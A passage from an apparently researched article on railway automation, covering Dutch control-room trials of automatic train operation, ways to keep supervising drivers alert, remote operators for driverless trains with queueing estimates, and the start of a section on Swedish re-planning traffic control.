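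The extra work came largely from the way Dutch controllers handle delays. When a passenger train is late today, the traffic controller changes when its route will be set, but not the planned times. The driver knows the train is late and drives accordingly. ATO drives to the planned times, so somebody has to correct the plan. In the simulation, the network controller did this, which is not normally part of that job, while the traffic controller no longer needed to adjust the route setting. Both groups said they had to take more actions and that their procedures no longer matched.

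Human drivers also make up for plans that are slightly wrong. Dutch controllers plan in minutes, but trains run to the second. The controllers wondered how ATO would cope with plans that had a train running at 100 km/h when its rolling stock could do only 80, and with bridges that stay open for unpredictable lengths of time. They saw some benefits, since an automatic train reliably tries to make up lost time and can report its arrival time more accurately, but they did not consider the present arrangement acceptable for real service.

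Much of this may have happened because the system was unfinished. The traffic software could not detect conflicts between trains or suggest solutions, so controllers had to work out the consequences of each change themselves. Only five of the 13 traffic controllers, and none of the network controllers, already knew the area. Technical problems also sometimes stopped the simulator, which may have raised the workload ratings and would lower anyone's trust, with good reason if the system was not ready.

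The fixed order of the sessions is a less obvious problem. ATO always came second, when people were more tired and had just learned a new display. They had also worked through the same scenarios that morning, which they said made the afternoon easier. Practice should have lowered their workload, so the increase is somewhat more convincing. But not everyone completed every rating, and only nine traffic controllers rated the late-train scenario with ATO, compared with 13 without it.

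The simulation could not include an accident or emergency, and because of the technical problems, the researchers did not analyse how well the trains ran. It therefore shows that automatic trains can add work in a control room that is not ready for them, but not whether passengers would have arrived sooner or anyone would have been less safe.

According to Dressler and colleagues, either suppliers could adapt the software to the way Dutch controllers divide their work, or the railway could redefine the jobs to match the European software. Either way, somebody has to keep the plan accurate enough for a train to follow, and some railways have made this the traffic controller's main task.

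## Can a driver in the cab be kept alert or given more to do?

Unlike a traffic controller, a GoA2 driver has no small jobs to break up a quiet spell between stations. A railway that keeps the driver in the cab can check that they are alert, using devices that require a response or sensors that monitor for drowsiness. Or it can change the work to give the driver more reason to pay attention.

The remedies address different problems. A supervising driver may miss a hazard, misunderstand what the train is doing, or have lost the skill to take over. Dressler and colleagues propose including the costs of such remedies in the business case for ATO. The drawbacks described below are mostly inferred from how each remedy works, because few experiments have measured them.

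| Remedy | Problem it addresses | Cost in capacity or energy |
|---|---|---|
| Vigilance device: the driver must respond at intervals | Detection, but only where sleep or collapse prevents it | Almost none, apart from a stop when a driver responds too late |
| Driver-state monitoring: sensors look for drowsiness | Detection | None, unless false alarms stop the train |
| Artificial events: the railway stages hazards | Detection | More needless braking |
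| Added tasks: questions or sums about the journey | Detection | None |
| Scheduled manual driving | Skill, perhaps also detection | Some of ATO's savings, on manual trips |
| Adaptive automation: control changes hands according to workload or the driver's condition | Detection, perhaps also understanding | The same, but at unpredictable times |
| Driver advisory system: the machine advises and the person drives | Detection and skill | Some of ATO's precision, on every trip |
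| Display of what ATO will do next | Understanding | None |
| Simulator training for rare failures | Skill and understanding | None on the line, but it uses drivers' working hours |

### Devices that demand a response

A dead-man's handle is a lever or pedal that the driver has to hold in place while the train moves. If the driver collapses and lets go, the brakes come on. Vigilance devices, called alerters in the United States, add a timer. When the driver has not touched the controls for a while, a light flashes and then a buzzer sounds. If the driver still does not respond, the train brakes.

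Drivers may be able to respond to an alerter without being fully awake. In August 1990 two freight trains collided near Sugar Valley, Georgia, at about 3:13 in the morning, killing three crew members. According to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation R-91-23 through -26* (1991), one driver failed to stop at a signal because he was asleep, distracted or inattentive. His alerter should have gone off about a minute after he last moved the throttle. It did not stop the train, so he had probably reset it. Its light flickered for about ten seconds before the buzzer sounded and was bright enough to see through closed eyelids. The NTSB thought he could have reset the alerter by reflex, without fully waking, by touching a switch such as the one for the wipers.

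Awake drivers also respond to warnings out of habit. British trains have a warning system that sounds a horn when the train approaches a signal at caution, and the driver must acknowledge it or the train brakes. Rad, Lefsrud and colleagues describe a survey of 277 British drivers in *Literature review on cognitive impacts of cab warning systems*. It found that 56 per cent had acknowledged a warning automatically at least once, although only 2 per cent did so daily. Train recorders showed some drivers reaching for the acknowledgement button before the horn sounded.

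Automatic driving makes these devices less useful. Some count any use of the controls as a response, so the driver has to press the pedal less often. *Towards cooperative management of fatigue and vigilance in railway operations* (Berdal, Gadmer and Richard) describes a version for trams that filters out repeated commands, so that a driver cannot satisfy it by absently pressing the same button. While the tram coasts, the driver gives no commands and the device has to use ordinary prompts. A GoA2 driver gives no commands between stations, so the device would have to rely on prompts for the whole run.

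An alerter may also register the machine's actions as the driver's. Occupational Health & Safety's *NTSB Issues Urgent Safety Recommendations to Ensure Alertness Devices Work as Intended* (2015) reports that automated events were resetting American alerters. ATO changes the power and brakes throughout a journey, so an alerter with this fault might never prompt the driver.

After Sugar Valley, the NTSB wanted an alerter that nobody could reset without thinking. By August 1997, according to the NTSB, the Federal Railroad Administration had approved money for a prototype. *Effectiveness of Cognitive-Based and Conventional Alerters for Locomotive Engineers* (Dattel, Popkin and Pollard, 2002) compared a conventional alerter with one that set a simple mental task. With the new device, students had their eyes closed for less of the night session and reacted faster in a separate daytime test. But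 only four students took part, and each used one device by day and the other by night, so comparing the devices at the same time of day also meant comparing different people.

*Counteracting the negative effects of high levels of train automation* (Spring, Mcintosh and Baysari, 2009) describes a planned test better suited to GoA2. People supervising an autopilot would answer 60 prompts in 70 minutes. One group would press a single button, and the other would choose among nine buttons to solve a sum based on upcoming speed signs and signals. The paper offers only predictions. The sums are attractive because drivers would have to look outside to solve them, but they would be looking for signs beside the track rather than people on it, and a line with ETCS may have no signals.

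### Sensors that look for drowsiness

In *Multi-Sensor Vigilance Detection in Train Drivers*, a 2025 rail human factors conference paper, Bosch, Hoyer and colleagues tested whether bodily signs can show when a supervising driver is becoming less alert. In a simulator, 14 professional drivers supervised three automated drives. They only had to respond to the dead-man's handle and sound the horn for objects on the track. During the second drive, they also did a demanding memory task for 55 minutes to tire them. The team then compared the third drive with the first on eight measures.

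Only the change in heart rate variability, the variation in the time between heartbeats, was statistically significant. Drivers missed more reminders from the dead-man's handle, blinked for longer and felt sleepier. These effects were large, but not significant with so few drivers and eight comparisons. Drivers also reacted more slowly to objects, the measure that matters most to a railway, but this difference was not significant either.

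Bosch and colleagues expected heart rate variability to rise with fatigue but report that it fell. They also state that every measure changed in the expected direction. The result is therefore difficult to use, since an alarm can't be set without knowing whether a rise or a fall indicates fatigue. The memory task also tired drivers by overloading them, whereas a GoA2 driver is more likely to have too little to do.

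Averages over a whole drive cannot show whether a sensor would catch a lapse as it happens. Dunn, Miller and colleagues (2026) examined this more closely for the Federal Railroad Administration in *Ensuring the Safe Operation of Automated or Partially Automated Locomotives*. Nine passenger-train drivers made long, dull night runs at 80 mph in a simulator. A camera above the controls monitored all of them, and five also wore eye-tracking glasses.

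The camera usually followed the driver's head well, but it followed the pupils poorly for more than half of each session, so its data often didn't show whether the driver was looking at the track. It lost one driver's head for more than four minutes. The glasses recorded another driver's eyes as closed for over three minutes, probably because the glasses had slipped.

Some of these failures came when monitoring was most needed, because tired drivers tended to stand up or move about to stay awake, and the camera then lost them. Yet the recordings suggest a real problem, as the camera recorded eight of the nine drivers closing their eyes for more than five seconds at least once. In five seconds, a train at 80 mph travels 180 metres. Dunn and colleagues concluded that neither device was ready for real cabs. More cameras would help but would cost more, and drivers may worry that managers will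 use the footage against them.

Even a perfect sensor would miss some lapses, because a driver can look straight at a hazard without noticing it, as probably happened at Notting Hill Gate. Alarms may also add to fatigue. Berdal and colleagues expect that repeatedly prompting a tired driver would improve performance for a while but prevent mental rest, leaving the driver more tired later.

### Staging hazards

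If drivers miss hazards because they have learned not to expect any, a railway could show them fake ones. Airports do this with baggage screeners by inserting images of fake weapons into X-rays. The view from a train is harder to alter, but a windscreen display could make a figure appear to be on the track.

Signal detection theory gives a rough estimate of the gain from adding artificial faults. Suppose a watcher has a sensitivity of 2, minds misses and false alarms equally, and sees one real fault in 1,000 observations. With the best criterion, this watcher catches only 0.7 per cent of faults. If the railway adds artificial faults until 50 observations in every 1,000 contain a fault, β (here the ratio of fault-free to faulty observations) falls from 999 to 19, and the best criterion falls from 3.45 to about 1.47. The watcher then catches about 32 per cent of the real faults. False alarms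 rise from almost none to six or seven per 1,000 observations, and on a railway some of those would be emergency stops.

This calculation assumes that drivers respond to a real hazard as readily as to a staged one. But 49 of the 50 faults are now artificial, so a driver who sees a figure on the track has good reason to think it is another test and may hesitate. The railway could require emergency braking every time, but then each test would stop the train. If it accepted a button press instead, drivers might press the button rather than brake for a real person.

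The evidence for artificial events comes from laboratories. People watching for signals in Reece's experiment maintained their detection rate when he added artificial ones, and Parasuraman and colleagues found that people caught more failures when the automation's reliability varied. Neither result shows how much artificial events would reduce trust in the automation on a railway. Bainbridge argues plausibly, but without measurements, that people stop trusting a machine that is deliberately made to fail. Staged hazards on the track would at least leave ATO itself as reliable as before.

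### Giving the driver something to think about

Naomi Dunn, who led the American sensor study, had earlier tested whether slightly harder work keeps people alert. In *Monotony*, she describes an experiment, also published with Ann Williamson, in which people drove a simulated train for over two hours on a very dull route. For some of them, the speed signs showed a sum instead of the limit. This small extra demand protected their performance throughout the drive. In a laboratory study with 40 people, performance was also better on the harder version of a monotonous computer task, although people's experience of the two versions was similar.

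Robinson and colleagues had ten train drivers make two simulated journeys, and during one an experimenter asked questions about the driving task at fixed intervals. The questions made drivers feel more alert and delayed their sleepiness, but did not measurably change their speed control or their responses to track workers and equipment faults. The simulator was built for training and recorded reaction times only coarsely, so the test could have missed a modest benefit. The drivers may also have made up for their boredom by trying harder.

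Research on cars suggests that the amount of extra work matters. Putting sums on speed signs did not help 60 people who drove a monotonous route for two hours. In another experiment, in which 92 people drove for 90 minutes, three spells of a memory task helped drivers keep up their performance, five gave no benefit, and doing the task continuously made performance worse. Breaks from driving also helped.

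The timing and content of a task may matter as well. In *A strategically timed verbal task improves performance and neurophysiological alertness* (2014), a well-timed verbal task improved people's driving during a tiring 90-minute drive. But Chan and Atchley found in *Effects of Cell Phone Conversations on Driver Performance* that talking on the phone made performance worse on a dull highway. For a train driver, a question about the next speed limit is probably safer than a chat because it keeps the driver's attention on the line.

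None of these participants was supervising ATO. In the driving experiments, they were controlling a vehicle, so the extra task competed with driving. A GoA2 driver has more attention to spare and might benefit more, but might also treat the quiz as the main job and look up from it only to answer a question about a speed sign.

### Returning control on a schedule

The best evidence for giving work back to people comes from a laboratory flight simulation. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, had people steer and manage fuel while automation monitored the engine gauges. For the first 40 minutes, participants caught few of the automation's failures. Some of them then monitored the gauges by hand for ten minutes. When the automation resumed, these participants detected significantly more failures than those who had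 never taken over. Detection improved whether everyone in a group took a turn or only those who were doing badly.

Ten minutes is a short time to spend for a lasting improvement, but the experiment differs from GoA2 in two ways. Its participants missed failures while busy with other tasks, whereas a GoA2 driver may miss a hazard because they have nothing to do. The participants also took back the same task they had been supervising. A driver who takes back speed control gets practice at noticing faults in speed control, which may not help them notice trespassers.

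The stronger argument for scheduled manual driving is therefore that it maintains skill. Rad and colleagues cite an experiment in which train drivers coped worse with degraded operation at higher levels of automation, though experience made up for part of the loss. Regular manual driving is the most direct way to maintain that experience.

If ATO cut energy use by 30 per cent, as its suppliers hope, driving one trip in ten by hand would reduce that saving by about three percentage points. The loss of capacity could be larger, because on a busy line one train that brakes too early delays all those behind it. A railway would probably schedule manual trips at quiet times and in good weather, so drivers would get little practice at stopping on wet leaves in the morning peak.

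Each manual spell also adds two changes of control. Over a year of 200 shifts, each with seven and a half hours of driving, a driver who took over for ten minutes in every hour would make about 3,000 changes. If one change in 1,000 left the driver confused about whether ATO was in control, this would happen three times a year. ATP would prevent the worst results, but the driver might expect ATO to stop the train at a platform when ATO was not engaged.

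Experiments disagree about how much switching between manual and automatic control affects operators. In a study with 24 people, Parasuraman and colleagues alternated the two every ten minutes and found no lasting loss of performance when people took back a task. But in simulations with 120 people, workload stayed higher for a while after a change of control. Railways can easily reduce the risk by switching while the train is standing at a platform.

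Another option is to divide the task instead of the time. In *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance*, Hancock (2013) had 12 pilots fly a simulator while software found targets on the ground. When the pilots had to fire the weapon themselves, they responded faster to a separate set of warning lights and gauges than when the software did everything. The railway equivalent might be for ATO to choose the braking point and the driver to start the braking. But if the driver was slow, ATO would have to brake anyway or let the train overrun. Drivers might also come to confirm each stop as automatically as they acknowledge a warning horn. Hancock's automated trials lasted only six minutes, too short for such a habit to form.

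### Letting workload or drowsiness decide

Adaptive automation would return control when the driver seemed to need more work, rather than at set times. *Adaptive Automation* (O'Hara and Higgins, 2020), a review for the US nuclear regulator, found that this approach generally improved performance and helped operators understand the automation. Evidence that it helped them recognise failures and recover was more limited. In one set of driving simulator experiments, however, automation that adjusted to the demands of the task raised workload and worsened performance.

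When a driver is drowsy, it is not obvious whether the driver or the automation should take control. Taking the controls might wake the driver up, but a drowsy person would meanwhile be driving the train. Dunn and colleagues suggest instead a system that slows or stops the train when it detects fatigue. Either response needs a reliable trigger. Their camera recorded 64 spells of inattention longer than ten seconds, and some were probably eye-tracking errors. That is about two for each hour of driving, which is too often for any railway to brake or change control.

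An unexpected handover could also create the confusion that the system was meant to prevent. The US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory (USAARL) warns that badly managed handovers can be catastrophic in high-stakes work. Its evidence concerns aircraft, which, unlike trains, cannot stop while the crew work out who is in control.

Berdal and colleagues suggest adapting the work so that it demands most alertness where the driver is most needed and allows rest elsewhere. Their proposal is only a concept and would use the driver's bodily signals to manage this. A railway could plan much of it from a map. For example, drivers could control the train by hand on slow approaches to busy stations, where a quick reaction is most likely to save someone, and ATO could drive the fast stretches, where the train often could not stop in time anyway.

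### Letting the machine advise

A driver advisory system calculates how to arrive on time using as little energy as possible, and gives the driver a target speed or a point at which to start coasting. The driver controls the train and ATP guards against mistakes, as at GoA1. The driver therefore has to keep acting throughout the journey rather than only monitor.

The closest evidence comes from cab signals. *Level of automation effects on train driver vigilance* found a trend for students with cab signals to do better than those with no aids. This suggests that extra information in the cab does not necessarily make a driver who is still driving less alert, but it does not show that advice about speed would have the same effect.

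Advice should capture a good part of the energy saving, because much of it comes from coasting at the right moment, which a driver can do when prompted. Advice is likely to help capacity less. Drivers follow it a few seconds late and not always consistently, so the railway has to leave more room between trains than it would with ATO.

The advice also appears on a screen, which may draw the driver's eyes from the track. Rad and colleagues report that some drivers using one American train control system said they looked at the display less after three weeks to a month, but others noticed no change even with experience.

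An advisory system may also weaken a driver's ability to plan ahead. In Casner's study, airline pilots kept their hand-flying skills but had more trouble keeping track of their position and thinking ahead. An advisory system leaves the driver to work the controls but takes over much of the thinking ahead, so the driver may get practice mainly in the skill less likely to fade. Switching the advice off for some trips would give drivers practice in planning a journey themselves.

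### Showing what ATO will do next

A GoA2 screen could show where ATO plans to start braking, its target speed and where the train will stop. Suppose a train approaches a station at 100 km/h and needs about 550 metres to stop. If ATO starts braking three seconds late and then brakes as usual, the train will overrun by 83 metres, or about four carriages. With the display, the driver would only have to see that the train has passed the planned braking point without slowing, rather than remember where it normally brakes and notice that it has not done so.

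Parasuraman's listening experiments suggest that this would help, because attention held up better when people did not have to compare each sound with one they remembered. O'Hara and Higgins also treat display design as key to making automation work with people. These arguments come from laboratories and other industries, and a trial with GoA2 drivers would be fairly cheap.

The display would not reduce capacity or increase energy use, but it would help only with faults in ATO. It could make drivers slower to notice a person on the track if they spent more time watching the screen. Projecting the information onto the windscreen would keep their eyes closer to the track. Rad and colleagues cite research, based on expert opinion and a simulator test, suggesting that such a display helps train drivers maintain situation awareness. But it also reduces workload, which may not help a driver who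 already has too little to do.

If the display shows ATO's own plan, it won't reveal an error in that plan to the driver, because the train will do exactly what the display shows. The signallers on the Cambrian line had this problem when their screen and the trains' speed limits depended on the same faulty software. If the display took the station's position from an independent source, the driver could catch at least some of these errors.

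### Practising rare failures

Simulator training lets drivers experience failures that they might otherwise meet once in a career. If a certain fault affects each driver about once in ten years, a driver who practises it four times in a morning handles it as often as in 40 years of driving. Rad and colleagues note that drivers can maintain their skills through frequent use or structured training, but that leaves open how often a driver who mostly supervises ATO would need simulator training.

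The experience of Casner's pilots suggests that drivers may need less time practising smooth braking than recognising that ATO has dropped out, working out which protections still apply, and planning the rest of the journey with part of the equipment switched off. Drivers also need to practise with the displays and rules they will use in service, because training on an older version could teach them the wrong meaning for a mode or a warning.

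Training is much less likely to improve detection. Drivers in a simulator expect something to go wrong and watch for it. They may stay watchful for a few shifts afterwards, like people who start a vigilance experiment after a practice session full of signals, until enough uneventful running restores their old expectations. A more realistic test would include long runs in which nothing happens, without telling drivers which runs those are, but the railway would then have to pay people to spend hours supervising a simulated train.

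## Would it be better to call in a remote operator only when needed?

If people struggle to keep watching a reliable machine, a railway could stop requiring anyone to watch. Niels Brandenburger and his colleagues at DLR propose running trains without a driver until they meet a situation the automation cannot handle. The train would then stop or slow down and call a remote operator, who would deal with the problem and return the train to automatic control. Early experiments suggest that this work is less tiring than supervising a train at GoA2. It is much less clear that the arrangement would be as safe, because the operator can help only if the train's equipment detects a situation it cannot handle.

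Brandenburger's paper for the European Union Agency for Railways starts from the Fitts list, a 1951 idea that engineers should give each task to the person or the machine, whichever does it better. He would therefore leave routine driving to the machine and the cases it handles badly to a person.

### One call from start to finish

In DLR's prototype control room, one operator is responsible for all the trains in an area. *Automation in Railway* (Naumann and Thomas-Friedrich, 2024) describes a large wall display that the operator shares with the traffic controllers. Between calls, the operator also handles planning and communication, according to *From GoA2 to Remote Operation* (Naumann and Brandenburger).

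Cogan and Milius (2023), in *Remote control concept for automated trains as a fallback system*, tested a simpler desk in a simulator in Berlin. Based mainly on their procedure, a call might go like this if a sensor failed between two stations:

1. The train stops. At the operator's desk a warning sounds, and the display changes from automated mode to a request for manual control.
2. The operator presses a button to accept. The main screen, which had been showing a map of the area, switches to the view from the front of the train.
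3. Another screen gives the reason for the stop and an instruction, such as driving by hand to the next station. The operator checks that this makes sense and tells the passengers what is happening.
4. If the operator cannot see the signal that applies to the train, the traffic controller has to confirm that it may move.
5. The operator drives on sight at up to 40 km/h, the limit that German rules already set for clearing a stretch of line after a disruption.
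6. At the station, the display offers a return to automatic mode and the operator accepts. If the sensor still does not work, the train has to wait for a technician.

When the problem is an animal on the line, the operator can hand the train back as soon as the animal has gone. If it has gone before the operator looks, the operator may only need to give the train permission to continue. Nick, Kluy and Deml (2026), in *Teleoperation in Rail and Tram Systems*, reviewed 20 publications on remote operation and found none about this kind of help, where the operator assists with a decision without driving the train.

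### Fatigue, workload and reaction time

The main comparison with GoA2 comes from *Task-induced fatigue when implementing high grades of railway automation* (Brandenburger, Naumann and Jipp, 2019), in which 32 professional drivers worked for two hours in a simulator. Some supervised automatic driving at GoA2, while others monitored automated trains from a control centre and drove them when asked to because of a disruption. Both groups became sleepier, as drivers had in the earlier GoA2 experiment by Brandenburger and colleagues, but the remote operators reported significantly less fatigue than the GoA2 drivers.

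The remote operators also reported a significantly higher workload, which is probably an advantage because GoA2 drivers have too little to do. But according to a literature review in Dreßler, Brandenburger and colleagues (2025), *HTO Analysis on Remote Shunting Operations*, even the remote operators' workload was low enough to count as underload. Brandenburger and Naumann (2018), in *Towards remote supervision and recovery of automated railway systems*, found a similar result with 20 German drivers, who liked the remote desk but rated their workload below the ideal at both task loads tested.

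The advantage over GoA2 therefore depends on how often trains need help. Naumann and Thomas-Friedrich warn that an operator who only monitors between disruptions faces much the same monotony as a GoA2 driver. They suggest giving the operator some of the traffic controller's work, or some remote driving when nothing is wrong.

The evidence on reaction time is weaker. The "supposedly quicker" reactions that Brandenburger reported for the European agency were to prompts, such as a braking instruction on the cab display. Quick responses to prompts would not show that remote operators are better at catching unannounced failures. *Remote Control of Automation*, Brandenburger's doctoral thesis (2021), also reports that people handled failures better in this role. But its chart of the effects, which the agency's paper reproduces, omits performance at GoA3 because he had no comparable measure.

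The comparison with GoA1 draws on separate experiments. Brandenburger thinks remote work could be better than today's driving in some respects, but his chart is only schematic and mixes observed effects with expected ones. Still, he plausibly argues that monotony causes much of the harm usually attributed to automation, which would explain why a more automated railway could be easier on its staff than GoA2.

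### What the cameras leave out

The most detailed field trial took place in Zurich in early 2024. Dreßler and colleagues had 24 drivers from the Swiss Federal Railways control a real locomotive in a shunting yard from an office in another part of the city. A safety driver stayed on board, and the speed limit was 30 km/h. The drivers met several objects on or beside the track:

| Object | How often drivers detected it | Average distance when they did |
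|---|---|---|
| Orange safety vest on a stake, standing in for a person | Always | 122 m |
| Red stop board | Always | 105 m |
| Signal changing unexpectedly to stop | Always | 89 m |
| Brake shoe, a small metal wedge on the rail | About one time in five | 43 m |

A train braking at 0.7 m/s² needs about 88 metres to stop from 40 km/h. An operator who recognised a person at 122 metres would have about three seconds to apply the brakes. That is enough for somebody who is already driving and looking ahead, but a person in dark clothes would be harder to see than one in an orange vest. The operator could not stop the train before hitting a brake shoe first seen at 43 metres.

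The trial had no comparison runs with the drivers in the cab, so it cannot show how many brake shoes they would have missed there. But the drivers rated every set of tasks as harder to do remotely than on the locomotive, and the set with the brake shoe as the hardest. They mostly blamed the picture quality, which better cameras and faster data links could improve.

Other losses are harder to make up for. The drivers could not feel the locomotive start, stop or roll, so some looked at the speedometer more often and had less time to watch the track. The team had also switched off the desk's sound to avoid disturbing noises. Berdal and colleagues expect the lack of motion and sound cues to overload remote drivers' vision, and the quiet spells between interventions to make them less vigilant.

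Few drivers complained about the delay between moving a lever and seeing the result. But one pointed out that a second or two could matter if somebody ran in front of the locomotive. At 40 km/h, the train travels 11 metres every second.

Naumann and Adam (2025), in *Human Factors evaluation of a tablet-based train remote control*, tested a much cheaper device. On a test track, 13 people drove a real train using a tablet. On DLR's workload scale, where 100 is ideal, their ratings averaged 103 to 105 when they were on the train or beside it and 110 when they drove from a control centre about a kilometre away. The difference is small, and the remote runs had long delays and interrupted video. An earlier test with a model railway had revealed a more dangerous problem. If the connection drops, the last picture can stay on the screen, so the operator may see a clear track when it is no longer clear.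 The later version had a time stamp that turned red when the video lagged.

The Swiss drivers had mixed feelings about the job itself. Some looked forward to working out of the rain, taking breaks with colleagues and no longer walking along the tracks. Others said they would miss driving or would find it hard to concentrate on a screen all day. One suggested alternating weeks in the office and on the locomotive, which would also maintain the feel for a train's movement that operators can't get at a desk. Another said that an operator's sense of safety changes "because you are not directly affected by an accident". In the Berlin simulator, the seven train drivers found the system less attractive and less stimulating than the 11 signallers did.

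### Starting in the middle

A remote operator may have been dealing with a different train a minute earlier and, unlike a driver in the cab, may not know where the train is or what it has just passed. In Zurich, drivers could work out exactly where the locomotive was in only 65 per cent of cases, though most knew the yard well. "Orientation is difficult when you are suddenly transferred," one of them said. An extra screen showing the yard's tracks and the routes set through it did not significantly help.

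*Situation Awareness in Remote Train Operation* (Schackmann, Dreßler and colleagues, 2026) reports an online experiment on the first moments after an alert, with 160 participants, 28 of them train drivers. After each alert, participants watched a ten-second video of a remote operator's screens and had to find the reason for the alert, which they could identify only in the first five seconds. They found 5.3 of the eight reasons on average, and the train drivers did no better than the others.

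Participants did a visual search task before half of the alerts. This cut their odds of finding the reason for the alert by about a third, which would lower a 60 per cent chance to 50. An alert that pointed to the relevant part of the screen more than doubled the odds, which would raise a 60 per cent chance to about 77. But participants who had been doing the search task answered more questions about the overall situation correctly, perhaps because the task had kept them alert. Side work may therefore help operators stay awake but make them perform worse in the first few seconds of a call.

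A five-second limit is too strict for a train that has already stopped, since the operator can take a minute to look around. It is more realistic for a train that slows down but keeps moving until the operator responds. This is a strong reason to stop the train before calling the operator wherever stopping is safe.

### When no call comes

Silent failures are the proposal's most serious weakness. If the equipment does not detect a problem, the train carries on with nobody looking out of the window. Suppose 20 trains each run for 18 hours a day and meet one problem in every 10 hours of running. Together they meet 36 problems a day. If the equipment misses only one in 1,000, a problem goes unreported about every four weeks.

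Many of these would be harmless, and a driver would miss some of the harmful ones. But on the Cambrian line, a driver eventually reported the missing speed restrictions. Nothing would have prompted an unattended train with the same corrupted data to call an operator.

Engineers can set the equipment to alert an operator on weaker evidence, but each extra false alarm stops a train and takes up the operator's time.

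People near the track make this trade-off especially difficult. Image recognition software labels both a passenger waiting for a train and somebody about to step in front of it as "person". In *Beyond object identification*, Müller and Schmidt (2024) showed 33 German train drivers 15 pictures of possible hazards and asked what made each one more or less dangerous. About 40 per cent of the drivers' 11,741 statements concerned the people in the pictures. Nearly a third of those were about the people's actions or state of mind, such as whether they had heard the train.

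The interviews show how drivers explain their judgements, but not how often the judgements are right. Drivers also saw only still pictures, so they had to infer more than they would on a journey. Even so, the findings expose a gap in the proposal, because the remote operator could make the same judgements only after the train's automated system had identified somebody on a platform as a reason to call.

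Drivers also do work that their job descriptions leave out. *Unraveling Metro Train Driver's Work*, based on interviews and observation, describes metro driving as far more varied than accelerating, braking and opening doors. Karvonen, Aaltonen and colleagues (2011) later concluded in *Hidden roles of the train driver* that fully automating a metro without accounting for these roles could reduce service quality and create safety problems. Müller and Schmidt mention some of the people those drivers watched with special care, including children, passengers with skateboards or wheelchairs, and anyone who seemed drunk. They also cite 2023 research by Jansson and colleagues on how drivers look after passengers and improvise in unusual situations.

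Unattended metros can do without much of this work because their platform doors and fences stop a drunk passenger from reaching the track even if nobody notices him. A main line with open platforms would need another way to replace the driver's judgement.

### How many trains can one operator look after?

A simple queueing model shows why staffing is awkward. Suppose each train generates one call every 10 hours on average, and a call takes 15 minutes on average. The call rate is only an assumption, but the call length is reasonable, because Naumann and Adam expect remote driving to last 10 to 20 minutes, and driving 10 km at 40 km/h takes 15 minutes. Suppose also that calls arrive randomly and independently, that their lengths vary randomly, and that one operator takes them in order. Mathematicians call this an M/M/1 queue.

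If λ is the number of calls per hour and μ is the number the operator can handle per hour, then:

- share of time busy: ρ = λ / μ
- average wait for an answer: ρ / (μ − λ)

Twenty trains generate two calls an hour, and the operator can handle four. The operator is therefore busy half the time, and the average wait is 0.5 ÷ (4 − 2) = 0.25 hours, or 15 minutes.

| Trains per operator | Time busy | Average wait |
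|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12.5% | 2 minutes |
| 10 | 25% | 5 minutes |
| 20 | 50% | 15 minutes |
| 30 | 75% | 45 minutes |

With 20 trains, half the callers get an answer at once and the rest wait 30 minutes on average. Passengers then wait about another 15 minutes while the operator deals with the problem. With five trains the wait is short, but the operator has no calls 87.5 per cent of the time, which brings back the boredom that the proposal was meant to cure. The formula overstates the longer waits because it ignores that a stopped train cannot call again. When this is taken into account, the average wait across all calls is about 12 minutes for 20 trains and 27 minutes for 30.

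False alarms also affect the wait. If engineers made the equipment more cautious and each of the 20 trains called twice as often while running, the average wait would rise from about 12 minutes to about 42, and about three trains would be standing still at any moment.

Waits are much shorter when operators share calls. If two operators together answer calls from 40 trains, each is still busy half the time, but the average wait falls from the 15 minutes in the table to five. With four operators for 80 trains, it is just over one minute. A large control centre could therefore keep its staff reasonably busy and still answer quickly. But each operator would have to cover more of the network, and participants in the model railway test found that they needed to know the route even when driving remotely.

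All these figures depend on calls arriving independently, but a power failure, a storm or a lost data link can stop many trains at once. If 10 of the 20 trains call together and each call takes 15 minutes, a single operator reaches the last one after two and a quarter hours. Five operators could start on the last trains after about 15 minutes, but on an ordinary day they would be idle 90 per cent of the time. Calls would probably also take longer, because the operators would need permissions from traffic controllers busy with the same disruption. If the railway had filled the operators' quiet hours with traffic control work, both jobs would be busiest at the same time.

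### Keeping an attendant on the train

At GoA3, each train still has a member of staff on board, so if ten trains stop, ten people can start work at once. DLR is studying a role it calls "train attendant plus", in which the attendant looks after passengers and drives the train with a tablet if the automation fails. A remote operator could advise the attendant instead of doing everything from a distance.

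An attendant can smell smoke, look under a door or lead passengers off a train. At GoA4, if the remote operator cannot solve a problem, technical staff have to travel to the train, which Naumann and Thomas-Friedrich expect could cause considerable delays. An attendant can also look out of the front window, and Naumann and Adam's results indicate that people had poorer situation awareness and a higher workload when video was their only view.

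Their last test was on a public line in northern Germany, where ten railway staff drove seven kilometres from the cab with a tablet and seven back from the passenger compartment, at no more than 40 km/h. The staff found the work slightly undemanding. But eight of the ten were train drivers, so the test cannot show how well an attendant who seldom drives would cope with having to start during a breakdown.

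Some unattended metro lines already have staff of this kind. Community of Metros' *COMET Preventing Human Failures in Train Operations and the OCC* describes "train captains" who work among the passengers instead of in a separate cab. It also reports that combining tasks makes jobs more varied, and that one metro recorded less absence among the staff with the widest range of tasks.

Attendants do not solve the problem of silent failures on the track ahead, because they are not watching the line while they check tickets. They may notice that a train has missed its station or is going unusually fast, but they are unlikely to see a trespasser in time. A railway that chose GoA3 would also still pay someone to be on every train, so it would have to justify the change by better service and more interesting work rather than by a smaller staff.

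## How can traffic controllers make the plan instead of approving it?

A remote operator usually starts work after a train has stopped, but a traffic controller can often start earlier, because a late train shows up on the timetable well before it gets in another train's way. Researchers at Uppsala University and the Swedish rail administration, Banverket, designed a system to use that time. In their approach, called control by re-planning, the controller continually edits the traffic plan and the machine carries it out. Newer research examines how AI could help make the plan without reducing the controller's job to clicking "accept".

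### From setting routes to editing a plan

The Swedish research began in 1996, according to the thesis *A human-computer interaction approach to train traffic control*. In *Train Traffic Control By Re-planning In Real-time*, Wikström, Kauppi and colleagues (2004) found that controllers often had to piece together the traffic situation from many separate information systems. Controllers spent their effort on the technical work of regulating traffic and usually dealt with problems only as they occurred. Kauppi, Wikström and colleagues (2006) argued in *Future train traffic control* that this often made delays longer than necessary.

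The new system was based on a paper graph that controllers already had, with time along one axis and the stations along the other. Each train is a line on the graph. On a single-track railway, two lines may cross only where trains can pass each other. If they cross anywhere else, the two trains are due to meet head-on, and somebody has to change the plan.

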